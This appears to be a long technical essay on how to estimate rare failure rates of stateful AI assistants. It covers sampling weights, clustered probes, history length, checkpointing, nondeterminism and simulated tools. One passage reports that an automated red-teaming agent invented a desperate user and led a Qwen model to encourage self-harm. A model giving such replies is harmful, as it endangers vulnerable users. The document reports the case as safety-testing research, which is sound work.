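Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, show that a tester can also search over inputs without access to a model's internals. They used a form of splitting, with reply length as the measure of progress, to find prompts that make models write extremely long replies. The method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 replies. However, the prompts are strings of tokens generated from random numbers using another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the resulting probabilities don't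 estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### Accelerated tests of self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars have used weighted tests on a much larger scale, because serious crashes are too rare for ordinary test drives. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, the rate for human drivers in the United States. This is the 3/n rule applied to miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

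Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) shortened such tests in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained the simulated cars around the test vehicle to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, then weighted the crashes by how likely those manoeuvres are in ordinary traffic. Tests of a real car on a track with simulated traffic around it were 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than tests in ordinary traffic conditions.

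Driving suits this method unusually well because a dangerous encounter lasts seconds, the distance between two cars is a natural measure of progress towards a crash, and traffic recordings show how often drivers cut in or brake hard. By contrast, a harmful state in an assistant may take months to develop, and its warning signs may be invisible.

One part of the method, interfering only at a few important moments, should carry over. Suppose a simulated user sends 1,000 messages, and the tester makes each of three key events, such as the user mentioning a new medicine, ten times as likely as usual. A history with all three events has a weight of 0.001, and the other 997 messages don't affect it. Making every message slightly more provocative would make the weights extremely uneven again.

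### Finding a failure without knowing its rate

Many testing methods look only for examples of failure. In red-teaming, people or models try to provoke bad behaviour. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on the work of the research organisation Transluce, describes an agent trained to write prompts that provoke such behaviour. The agent invented a depressed user in a desperate situation, and a Qwen model responded by encouraging self-harm. Goodfire's *model diff amplification* exaggerates the differences between a model before and after its final training, so that rare side effects of that training become common enough to see.

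A developer can start fixing a failure after seeing one example, but one example can't show whether the failure will affect ten users or ten million. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can also miss common ones by covering the wrong inputs.

To turn a search into an estimate, the tester has to know how likely the search was to produce each example. According to Wu and Hilton, any red-teaming method can become importance sampling if the tester can calculate the ratio of an example's probability under the original distribution to its probability under the search. This is possible in principle for an amplified model, because it and the original model both assign a probability to every token, but not for a conversation that a human expert invented, because nobody knows how likely the expert was to write it.

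An invented conversation can still help a tester choose what to count. Suppose an expert finds that the assistant gives dangerous advice after a user corrects their list of medicines three times. The tester can search the logs for everyone who has made three such corrections, measure their share of all users, and run a random sample of their histories through the candidate model. The tester should exclude the expert's conversation from the calculation because the expert chose it for its failure. Real users who make three corrections may get dangerous advice much less often.

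## How many states are needed, and how long should each history be?

Replies from the same state tend to go wrong together, so probing one state many times gives less information than spreading the same number of probes across different states. Testers may be tempted to build a few states and probe each one many times, because building a state usually takes far more work than asking one more question once it exists.

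### Why 50 probes on one state are not 50 tests

Suppose an assistant has stored a false note that a user can safely take ibuprofen. If the tester asks 50 questions about pain relief and gets 50 dangerous answers, all 50 come from the same note. The tester learns that this state is dangerous, but learns hardly anything about how many other users have a state like it.

As before, f(s) is the failure rate in state s, and R is its average over states. The variance of a single probe's result in a randomly chosen state has two parts:

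R(1 − R) = Var[f(s)] + E[f(s)(1 − f(s))]

The first part comes from differences between states, and the second from differences between replies within a state. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of ordinary test scores in the same way, with questions in place of states. The correlation ρ between two probes of the same state is the between-state share of the total:

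ρ = Var[f(s)] / [R(1 − R)]

With k states and m probes per state, the variance of the estimated failure rate is:

Var(estimate) = [R(1 − R) / (k m)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The last factor is the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's work in 1965 on surveys that sampled people within neighbourhoods. Dividing the number of probes by the design effect gives the number of independent tests that would be equally precise. With ρ = 0.2:

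| Design | Probes | Design effect | Worth in independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 state, 50 probes | 50 | 10.8 | 4.6 |
| 100 states, 50 probes each | 5,000 | 10.8 | 463 |
| 1,000 states, 5 probes each | 5,000 | 1.8 | 2,778 |
| 5,000 states, 1 probe each | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |

However many probes a tester runs on a single state, they give no more information than 1/ρ independent tests, or five in this example. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives the same limit for repeated ratings of one item. The formula also assumes that the tester draws new probes for each state. If every state gets the same 50 probes, a poor choice of probes causes an error that adding more states can't remove.

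When a model fails only in a few harmful states, ρ is roughly the failure rate in those states. If the model fails 90% of the time there, ρ is about 0.9 and a second probe of the same state adds very little information. The 3/n rule for tests without failures then applies to the number of states instead of the number of probes, so after 100 states without a failure, up to about 3% of states could still be harmful.

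### How large is the correlation?

No study cited here has measured ρ for states built from months of use, and the values for other kinds of test vary widely. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studied an agent that writes to its own memory store. With ten runs for each of 36 facts, ρ was 0.077, so the 360 runs were equivalent to about 213 independent runs. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), models answered each of 120 prompts 20 times. ρ was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent answers.

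The correlation was much higher in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. It averaged about 0.9, so the whole benchmark was only as informative as about 130 independent questions. For a score of 75%, the margin of error grew from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5, too wide to distinguish the three leading models.

A tester therefore has to estimate ρ in a pilot, for instance with 50 states and ten probes each. A much smaller pilot would be risky. According to *GYROval* (2026), standard corrections for clustered data need about 50 clusters, and with only 11 to 20 clusters, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model of the clusters when data are scarce.

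The design effect is useful for planning, but *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes it as only an approximation. For the final result, *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* recommends a cluster bootstrap instead. For states, this means drawing whole states at random with replacement, recalculating the failure rate, and repeating this thousands of times to see how much the rate varies.

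States from the same user's history also resemble each other, so each user should be treated as one cluster. The quarterly version of the benchmark by Uddin and colleagues has 300 questions but only ten simulated people. If ρ were 0.2, those questions would provide about as much information as 44 independent ones.

Correlation helps when the tester compares two models on the same users. An unusually difficult user affects both scores, so much of that effect cancels out in the difference. Miller recommends analysing such paired differences wherever possible.

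### What does another state cost?

If C is the cost of building a state and c the cost of one probe, the most precise estimate for a fixed budget comes from this number of probes per state:

m = √[(C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

The next table applies this to a budget equal to the cost of 100,000 probes, again with ρ = 0.2.

| Cost of one state, in probes | Best number of probes per state | States | Worth in independent tests |
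|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 6,250 | 18,750 |
| 100 | 20 | 833 | 3,472 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 94 | 442 |

Replaying a short logged prefix takes little compute. Generating a six-month history in which the candidate writes 500 replies takes at least as much as running several hundred probes, and more if the model trains during use. If creating a state takes as much compute as 100 probes, testing 1,000 states with 5 probes each takes seven times as much compute as testing 100 states with 50 probes each, and gives six times as much information. Fifty probes per state can therefore be a sensible choice, as long as the tester doesn't report them as 50 independent tests.

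These figures are for estimating an average failure rate. Finding rare harmful states requires sampling more states than the formula suggests. A sample of 94 states has a 39% chance of missing a kind of state that occurs in 1% of users, and extra probes don't reduce that chance.

### Benchmarks on a used disk

The other way to use a testing budget is to make each history longer. Researchers who study file systems, the software that organises files on a disk, faced the problem of history length in the 1990s. Their benchmarks normally ran on empty disks, but as people create and delete files, the free space breaks into small pieces and the system has to scatter new files across the disk.

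Smith and Seltzer (1997), in *File System Aging*, found that reading files from a copy of a seven-month-old file system that was 75% full was up to 77% slower than from an empty one. Testing on empty disks could also obscure or exaggerate differences between designs. Two methods of choosing where to put files performed almost identically on empty disks, but after a simulated ten months one was up to 50% faster. Another improvement raised speed by as much as 87% on an empty disk but only 43% on an aged one.

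Smith and Seltzer aged a disk by replaying 215 days of file activity, about 1.3 million operations, in 39 hours. They reconstructed most of this activity by comparing nightly snapshots of a real file system to see which files had been created, changed or deleted. The snapshots often missed files that existed for less than a day, so the researchers added similar activity from a separate seven-day record.

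The simulated disk was realistic but less fragmented than the real one. On the real disk, 18.5% of blocks were not next to the preceding block of the same file, compared with 12.4% on the simulated disk. The two matched closely for the first half of the period, but the simulation then missed several large changes. Smith and Seltzer attribute the differences to guesses they had to make, especially about when files were deleted and what the short-lived files did. A tester who rebuilds a user's history from incomplete logs could have the same problem, and might not notice it in a test that covers only the first few months.

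Kadekodi, Nagarajan and colleagues (2018) later pointed out in *Geriatrix* that this method and other earlier tools reproduced scattered files but not scattered free space, which matters more on solid-state drives. Their tool reproduces both. Ageing a disk with it slowed some file systems on these drives by as much as 80% and changed the published ranking in some comparisons. Of 20 file-system papers they examined, 13 neither aged the disk nor discussed ageing.

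Geriatrix recreated nine years of disk ageing in about seven hours, but the copy was imperfect. A large new file broke into 2,250 pieces on the artificially aged disk and 1,368 on the real one. For a stateful model, this suggests checking behaviour as well as visible features of the state, because a simulated memory can have the right number of notes and still lead to different answers.

Real records of disk activity are as hard to obtain as long chat histories. In *How to Fragment Your File System*, Conway, Bakshi and colleagues (2017) instead used the public history of changes to the Linux kernel's source code. After every 100 updates, they measured how long it took to search all the files, then copied the files to a fresh disk and searched again. Because both disks held the same files, any difference in search time came from the history.

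Testers can make a similar comparison for an assistant's memory by entering everything currently true about a user into a fresh memory, then testing the assistant with each memory on the same probes. If the assistant fails only with the old memory, the cause is how that memory developed, for example outdated notes that nobody removed. The comparison is harder for a model that stores information in its weights, because entering the facts means training a fresh copy on them.

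### When has a state settled?

Manufacturers of solid-state drives need a rule for when to stop. A new drive is unusually fast at first and slows down with use. SNIA's *SSS PTS 2.0.2* (2025), a storage industry association's performance specification, sets out how to prepare a drive before measuring it:

1. Purge the drive, so that it behaves as nearly as possible as if it were unused.
2. Precondition it with a standard workload. For the test of response times, this means writing twice the drive's capacity.
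3. Repeat the test workload in rounds until the results reach a steady state.

The drive is in a steady state when its last five rounds meet two conditions. The gap between the highest and lowest results must be no more than 20% of their average, and the best-fit straight line through the results must rise or fall by no more than 10% of the average. Readings of 112, 109, 106, 103 and 100 meet the first condition, because the gap is only 11% of the average, but fail the second, because the line also falls by 11%, which shows that the drive is still slowing down. If the drive hasn't settled after 25 rounds, the tester can continue or stop, but must state in any report on the unsettled drive that it hadn't settled.

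The same limits would work badly for rare failures. Suppose a model's true failure rate stays at 4%, and the tester runs 1,000 independent tests in each of five rounds. By chance alone, the gap between the highest and lowest measured rates would average about 36% of the true rate. Reducing that average to 20% would take more than 3,000 independent tests per round, and more if the probes were correlated.

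A steady state is also not always the right target. Micron, a drive manufacturer, measures drives for businesses in their steady state, but says that people buying drives for personal computers choose them by how they perform when new. Similarly, a tester who wants to know what users will experience in the first week needs to test the model before its state settles.

For models, the larger problem is that a period of stable results may not last. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, followed agents with fixed weights over 50 to 200 sessions, using ten memory systems and six models. Accuracy generally fell, but the speed and pattern of the decline depended on the memory system. The researchers distinguish gradual decline, as similar memories accumulate or summaries lose details, from changes caused by an event, such as a user changing a preference or a company replacing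 the model behind the memory. No stopping rule can detect an event that hasn't happened yet. If a user gets a new job in month seven, five steady rounds in month six can't show whether the assistant will keep using the old one.

Testers can deliberately include events such as a change of model partway through a history. Zhu and colleagues replaced the model at a chosen session and compared the result with a run that kept the old model. Systems in which the model itself maintained the memory lost facts they had kept before the switch, while systems that search through stored records were almost unaffected.

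### Plotting failures against age

A tester can choose several ages in advance, such as one day, one week, one month, three months and six months, and plot the failure rate at each instead of waiting for a state to settle. Early measurements should be closer together if change is fastest at the start. In one of Conway and colleagues' tests, searches took twice as long after 100 updates and ten times as long after 1,100, but only about twenty times as long after 10,000.

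Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, used this design to test safety. They built memories from histories of different lengths, froze them, and ran the same probes on each without saving the answers. They also ran each probe with no memory. An automated judge looked for unsafe replies, such as leaked private information or unauthorised promises, and its verdicts matched human judgments in about 91% of 855 cases. Failures caused by memory became more common as the history grew, although none of the histories contained an attack.

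Their study of a mailbox from Enron, an American energy company, shows why the probes have to stay the same. The 1,867 emails ran from January 2000 to August 2001, as the company approached collapse and the messages became more numerous and sensitive. Cumulative failures rose both for an agent with memory and for one without it, so a tester looking at a simple plot over time would have mistaken the effect of changes in the emails for an effect of memory.

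The rates don't describe real use, because many of the probes came from a set chosen for having caused failures in a pilot. A random set showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The measure counts only failures that memory adds, so a tester who wants the failure rate in deployment also has to count those that would have happened without memory.

If the probes and users are representative, the tester can estimate R by weighting the failure rate at each age by the share of requests that reach states of that age. As users stay longer, the tester can update those shares without rerunning the histories. The curve doesn't measure failure rates beyond the last age tested, so the longest history should reach at least the age of the oldest states the test is meant to cover. Following the same users throughout keeps the tester from mistaking a change in the sample for an effect of age.

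### What is lost when months become hours?

Smith and Seltzer could replay seven months in 39 hours because their file system responded to the order of operations, not to the time between them. An assistant's history can also be replayed faster if its state depends only on the messages and replies, but not if software revises memories overnight or deletes old ones after 90 days. Replaying six months in an afternoon might then trigger the overnight revision once, or never, instead of about 180 times.

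The tester can correct for some of this with a simulated clock. Every message gets a realistic date that the assistant can see, and scheduled processes run when they are due on that clock. Without the clock, a holiday that the assistant's notes describe as "next month" could remain in the future throughout the test.

Idle time can also change a state. One of SNIA's tests alternates five seconds of writing with pauses of 5 to 50 seconds, because some drives reorganise their data during the pauses and speed up. For a model that changes its weights, the equivalent might be training that runs while the user is away, though this is an analogy, not a measured effect.

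Outside events are harder to compress into a fast replay. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026), based on months of real use of a coding agent, describes "silent memory death", in which an index or another part of the memory system stops working while everyone still trusts it. If this happened once every six months on average, a ten-hour replay would have about a 0.2% chance of including it, so a tester who wants to know how the assistant behaves afterwards has to switch off part of the memory system. Testers also have to add changed web pages and new product features, which a fast replay will otherwise omit.

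### Does the probe depend on the history?

A long history is wasted if the model can answer the probe without it. *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models give the expected answer when the text they can see doesn't determine it.

The researchers used artificial logs of devices that switch between channels. Suppose the visible part of a log shows a device switching to channel A, and the question is which channel it used at a later time. If the log might continue past the visible part, a hidden entry could have moved the device to channel B. To prove that the visible text was insufficient, the researchers constructed two valid histories with the same visible text but different answers. They told the models to reply "undetermined" in such cases.

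| Result on 203 insufficient logs | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the answer from the full log | 87 | 85 |
| Replied "undetermined" | 7 | 21 |

An ordinary memory test would have counted more than 40% of these replies as correct, although the models could only have guessed. Qwen matched more answers with the shortened logs (181 out of 320) than with the complete ones (166). The logs were short and artificial, and the researchers had turned off both models' reasoning, so the percentages may not apply to real conversations.

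Paired histories are more widely useful. For Marta, the simulated nurse who stopped counting calories on her doctor's advice, the tester can create a second history identical to the first except that she never mentions the change. A correct meal plan should ignore the old calorie limit in the first history and respect it in the second. A model that treats the limit the same way in both must be wrong in one. The tester should also try the probe in a fresh state, since a model that suggests vegetarian meals to everyone would appear to remember that Marta is a vegetarian.

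Probes that don't need the history still belong in an estimate of the deployed failure rate, but the tester should report them separately from the probes that measure memory. Otherwise, a model that remembers nothing could score well on memory by answering probes that don't require it.

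## Can a test state be saved, restored and rebuilt exactly?

A tester has to return to the same state to ask the model twenty questions from that state, or to repeat another team's test. The tester can load a checkpoint or rebuild the state by running the logged history through the model again. Loading is more exact, but a checkpoint usually works only with the model that produced it. Rebuilding works with any model, but the result can vary between attempts, even with the same model and log.

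### What a checkpoint has to contain

For a chatbot without memory or tools, the text of the conversation and the exact model version are nearly enough to rebuild a test state. Assistants that act on a user's behalf also change data outside the model. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore carry both the assistant's memory and the state of the applications it uses from each session to the next. If a tester restored only the memory, the assistant might remember making a booking that is missing from the user's calendar.

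| What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the base model and of the software that divides text into tokens | The same history leads to different replies |
| Fast weights | The model loses what it learned from the user |
| Context and recurrent state | The model loses its place in an open conversation |
| Optimizer state | The next weight update is different |
| Memory text, with dates, and its search index | The assistant finds different notes |
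| Version of the retrieval model, which turns notes and questions into vectors for searching | New searches no longer match the old index |
| System prompt and settings | The model follows different instructions |
| Random seeds | The model samples different words |
| Clock and scheduled processes | Memories expire or change at the wrong time |
| Files, databases and tools | The same tool call returns a different result |

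It is easy to forget to save the state of the optimizer, the procedure that changes the weights during training. Many optimizers keep a running record of earlier changes. In a simple version, each step is 0.9 times the previous step plus a new training signal. If the previous step was 1.0 and the new signal is 0.2, the next step is 1.1. If the model is restored from a checkpoint that omits the record, the next step is only 0.2.

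Recurrent state takes up little space. Suppose a model has 32 layers with 16 heads each (heads are parallel parts of a layer), and every head keeps a 128 by 128 matrix at 2 bytes per number:

32 × 16 × 128 × 128 × 2 bytes = 16,777,216 bytes ≈ 16.8 MB per user

A test with 5,000 states would need about 84 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. By contrast, the attention cache of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, grows by about 131 kB per token, so it reaches 16.8 MB after 128 tokens. A history of 34,000 tokens, the two-week average for the students in Jain and colleagues' study, would need about 4.5 GB. Saving the text and recomputing the cache takes much less storage.

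Fast weights vary more in size. An adapter with 10 million parameters takes 20 MB at 2 bytes each. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages per parameter, usually at 4 bytes each, which adds 80 MB.

### Checkpoint or log?

Checkpoints provide the copies needed for repeated probes and multilevel splitting, but they can't show how a new candidate model would have developed. Another model's layers may differ in size, and even if they don't, the saved numbers may represent something different in that model. Checkpoints also contain personal data. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, point out that deleting an original record leaves behind whatever the system derived from it.

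A tester can build a state for any candidate from a sufficiently detailed log. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) recommends recording the context the model received, its output, every tool call and result, retries, safety filter decisions and each state change.

To rebuild the memory of a system that rewrites each session into notes, testers need a log of the session boundaries as well as every message. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) tested two such systems, Mem0 and MemU. When the researchers joined sessions into longer ones, the systems stored less information, although the dialogue contained the same amount. Accuracy rose and fell irregularly as the sessions became longer.

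It makes sense to keep both checkpoints and the interaction log. The tester can use checkpoints for the main test and rebuild a small sample of states from the log. If the same probes give similar results on the checkpointed and rebuilt states, a second team can probably reproduce the test from the log alone.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same reply

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same input should give the same reply. In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers and the result depends on the order of addition.

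Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which explains why the order changes. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch. The fastest way to add up the numbers depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how many people are using the server. Each calculation is repeatable for a given batch, but a user can't control whose requests are in it.

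The company asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company replaced the relevant calculations with batch-invariant versions, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

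This consistency makes the model slower. Generating 1,000 short replies with the smaller Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives the slowdown as 61.5% of throughput, but 42 seconds is 61.5% more time than 26, which means 38% less throughput. The paper puts the overhead at about 34% after further work by the developers of SGLang, a popular program for running language models.

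Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found that throughput fell by 24% to 36% when they switched on SGLang's deterministic mode for Llama-3.1-8B. When just one request in a batch of 11 needed a deterministic reply, the whole batch slowed from a total of 931 tokens per second to 415. Their own system generates tokens normally, checks them in groups of a fixed size and rewrites everything after the first mismatch. It produced 911 tokens per second in the same situation.

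A tester who builds thousands of states needs every reply to be deterministic. *CoRun* (2026) is designed for that case. It pads batches to controlled sizes to keep the calculations the same, and it was 15% to 324% faster than batch-invariant software.

### Does a rebuilt state match the original?

While a model writes a reply, it computes its internal state one token at a time. When it later reads the same reply from a log, it can process many tokens together, which may change the order in which it adds numbers. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on identical text and counted a match only if the model's scores for every possible next token were exactly equal.

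| Software | Matches for Llama3.1-8B, out of 384 | Matches for Gemma3-4B, out of 384 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, normal mode | 53 | 5 |
| vLLM, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
| vLLM, deterministic, Triton | 384 | 192 |
| SGLang, normal mode | 59 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 3 | 3 |
| Vosti | 384 | 384 |

vLLM is another program for running language models, and FlashAttention 3 and Triton are different ways of carrying out the attention calculations. A deterministic mode that works for one model can fail for another, so a tester should check the exact combination before relying on it. However, these are very strict comparisons, and a tiny difference in the scores often leaves the chosen word unchanged.

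Vosti, the researchers' own system, also passed their tests on five other models. It generated tokens faster than vLLM's deterministic modes but more slowly than the normal ones. A machine-checked proof shows that batching and cache reuse don't change its results, under certain assumptions about the compiler and the chip. The guarantee covers only one fixed setup, not other chips, compiler versions or number formats. A second tester with different hardware may therefore be unable to reproduce a state bit for bit, even with the same log and software.

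These fixes only partly solve the problem for models that change their weights during use. Thinking Machines Lab notes that some common software for training attention layers adds numbers in whatever order the processor's cores finish. Identical updates can then produce slightly different weights, even on a machine with no other users. Another method avoids this but needs 40% more computation for that step.

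### How a small difference grows

A rounding difference doesn't always grow. In the delta rule described earlier, suppose two copies of a memory matrix differ by D and both receive the same keys and values. After the next update, the difference is:

D_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) D_(t−1)

I is the identity matrix. If the key has length 1, the update multiplies the part of the difference along that key by 1 − β and leaves the rest unchanged, so the difference either shrinks or stays the same. In a full model this holds only approximately, because small differences in the lower layers also change the keys and values in the higher ones.

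The rounding difference matters when it changes a word in the assistant's reply. Suppose the assistant in the warfarin example is almost equally likely to ask about other medicines or to recommend ibuprofen straight away. Rounding could then determine whether it ever learns about the warfarin, and the resulting difference in memory between two runs could still lead to different answers months later.

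Gond and colleagues saw replies diverge in this way when they ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions of a reply often matched for hundreds of tokens, but most had almost no matching stretches after the first different token. Coding agents can diverge sooner. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that setting the temperature to zero moved the typical first difference from token 5 to token 56 for one model and from token 9 to token 32 for another, which is a short delay when an agent may write thousands of tokens in a task.

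If each reply has a probability d of differing in a way that affects the state, the chance that a rebuilt history of T replies still matches is:

(1 − d)^T

With d = 1% and 500 replies, the chance is 0.7%.

A tester can prevent most of this by feeding the recorded replies back to the model instead of generating new ones. If the candidate wrote those replies during the original run, the history is still on-policy. The notes in memory may still change, because a model has to write them again. The internal state can also differ even when the transcripts are identical, because rounding can change the cache. Gond and colleagues' system therefore replaces the cache after each check, even when all the tokens match.

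### What counts as reproducing a result?

A test can be reproducible in some respects and not in others, so the tester should specify which level the evidence supports.

| Level | What matches | What the tester can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Bit for bit | Every saved number and every reply | Anyone with the same setup can replay this exact failure |
| Behavioural | The verdict on each probe in each state, even if the wording differs | This history reliably leads to this failure |
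| Statistical | The failure rate over many histories, within sampling error | The model fails about this often in this population |

Two test runs can have similar totals even when many individual results differ. *ReFold* (2026) ran seven versions of an agent twice on the same 50 tasks at temperature zero. For six of them, the number of solved tasks changed by one to three. One of those six solved 37 tasks in the first run and 39 in the second, but it failed three tasks it had solved before and solved five it had not. Either total is a fair estimate of how often that version succeeds, but neither list of solved tasks reliably shows which ones it will solve next time.

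One exact repeat doesn't show that a setup is deterministic. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), the researchers reran one set of 80 tasks with a different graphics driver, and every run matched the original exactly. But in the same paper, only 100 of 180 pairs of runs at temperature zero had identical raw output.

A tester can estimate a failure rate without getting identical replies. Suppose two teams each run 5,000 independent tests on a model that fails 1.5% of the time. The standard error of the difference between their results is √(2 × 0.015 × 0.985 / 5,000), or about 0.24 percentage points, so results of 1.3% and 1.7% would be consistent with each other.

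Running every test with the same random seed would also hide some of the variation that users experience. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used a temperature of 1.0, the default for most providers, and tools that always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the models. A safety tester could use this setup with many seeds to measure failure rates, and save the seed of each failure to investigate later.

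### Building the same memory more than once

Several studies have rebuilt an assistant's memory repeatedly from the same history. *MemCode* (2026) ran a memory test six times at temperature zero, rewriting the memory each time. The system answered between 77.9% and 78.7% of 1,540 questions correctly. *SubtleMemory* (2026) reran six memory systems on two histories, and the scores changed by 0.85 percentage points on average. The two runs agreed on 91% to 96% of individual questions, so up to 9% of the results changed even though overall scores changed little.

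High agreement between runs would be less reassuring for rare failures. If a model fails 1% of the time and the failures in two runs are unrelated, the runs still agree on about 98% of probes. A tester should report how many of the failures in the original run occurred again.

Some memory systems vary much more. *MEME* (2026) rebuilt four systems' memories five times from the same ten histories. The largest standard deviation for a single type of question was 15 percentage points, in a system that makes several model calls to search its memory for each answer. That figure is imprecise because it comes from only ten histories.

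Task order can affect test results more than randomness in the model's sampling. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) reports standard deviations of 1.8 points from task order and 1.1 points from sampling on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. If the two effects are independent, order accounts for about 73% of their combined variance. A tester who saves the random seed but not the order of the sessions therefore leaves the larger source of variation uncontrolled.

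Repeated builds also help distinguish a lasting fault from bad luck, which a single run cannot do. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) chose 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least half the time without memory. With a memory that a model kept rewriting, a third of the puzzles were unsolved in all ten runs after one pass, and 40% after ten passes.

These studies measure how well assistants remember or solve tasks, not how safely they behave. A harmful reply may depend on a single note, so a small change in average accuracy could come with a large change in safety test results.

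### Moving a memory to a new model

When a company replaces a model, the new one often inherits notes from the old one. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026), changing the model that writes the memory moved accuracy by only a few points for most systems. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, found larger effects when they swapped memories between two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

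The researchers used 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each. The answers were random codes, so neither model could know them from training and no language model had to judge the replies. As controls, they removed the memory, supplied the correct evidence and damaged the notes, to check that the scores fell and recovered as expected. They also set four hypotheses before collecting the main results.

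The table shows accuracy with two kinds of memory. Free-form notes are summaries in ordinary language. In structured records, every fact has to fit a fixed form, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date.

| Who reads the memory | Whose memory | Free-form notes | Structured records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Its own | 37.6% | 84.6% |
| Llama | Qwen's | 47.5% | 84.5% |
| Qwen | Its own | 47.2% | 98.8% |
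| Qwen | Llama's | 33.9% | 98.8% |

The structured records worked equally well whichever model had written them. Their high scores are partly due to the task, because the researchers designed the form around the kinds of facts the questions asked about. Qwen scored 13.3 percentage points lower when it used Llama's free-form notes instead of its own, while Llama scored 9.9 points higher with Qwen's. These changes nearly cancel out, so the average didn't support the researchers' hypothesis that changing the writer would lower scores by more than five points.

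Llama's notes seem to have left out more. In an earlier check, they contained 64.5% of the necessary evidence, compared with 85.6% for Qwen's. Rewriting the notes in the new reader's style didn't help. Rereading the same saved memory changed accuracy by only 0.16 points, so a saved copy was stable.

A tester should therefore try a candidate model with both its predecessor's notes and its own. This covers long-standing users, whose notes on launch day will come from the older model, as well as people who join later. If the older model wrote poor notes, the candidate could fail more often in its first week than it will with new users.

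Search indexes can also fail without an obvious error. Goyal and Ray replaced one version of a retrieval model with another that produced vectors of the same length. Rebuilding the whole index improved accuracy by 11.9 points, while rebuilding half of it improved accuracy by only 5.0, and the system kept running with no obvious sign of a problem.

Rebuilding from the original history sometimes repaired a poor memory. When Qwen rewrote its notes from the full history, it recovered at least 90% of its usual performance in 34 of 48 cases, at a typical cost of $0.76. Llama did not recover in any case because it reached its output limit every time. With only the old notes, neither model ever succeeded. These results come from two small models and scripted histories, so the exact losses may not apply to larger assistants.

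The controls exposed four bugs before the main runs. The software cut answers short, scored contradictory facts wrongly, built some contradictions incorrectly and reused stored answers in repeats that should have been independent. Reusing answers is especially dangerous in a test of reproducibility, because the repeats would match perfectly even if the model's behavior were not reproducible. Three more bugs appeared during the repair experiment, including one that treated reaching the output limit as a crash instead of a failed repair.

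### Rebuilding the world outside the model

An agent's tools add state outside the model and its memory. A coding agent may read files, run tests and look up information on a company's network, and the files, test results and information can all change after the original session. Letting an unreleased model repeat the work on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to simulate the tools instead. They tested it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used the coding agent Codex. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 repeated the last turn, and another copy of GPT-5.4 supplied the tool results with four aids:

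- **The original session:** If the new agent made the same tool call, the simulator could return the same result. It could also reproduce temporary faults, which may matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
- **The code as it was at the time:** The simulator could run many commands on a copy of the files in an isolated environment and return the real output.
- **Past tool calls:** A searchable database showed what particular tools normally return.
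- **Read-only network access:** The simulator could look up information without changing anything.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw the real and simulated versions of the last turn in random order and had to identify the real one. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% with all four, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

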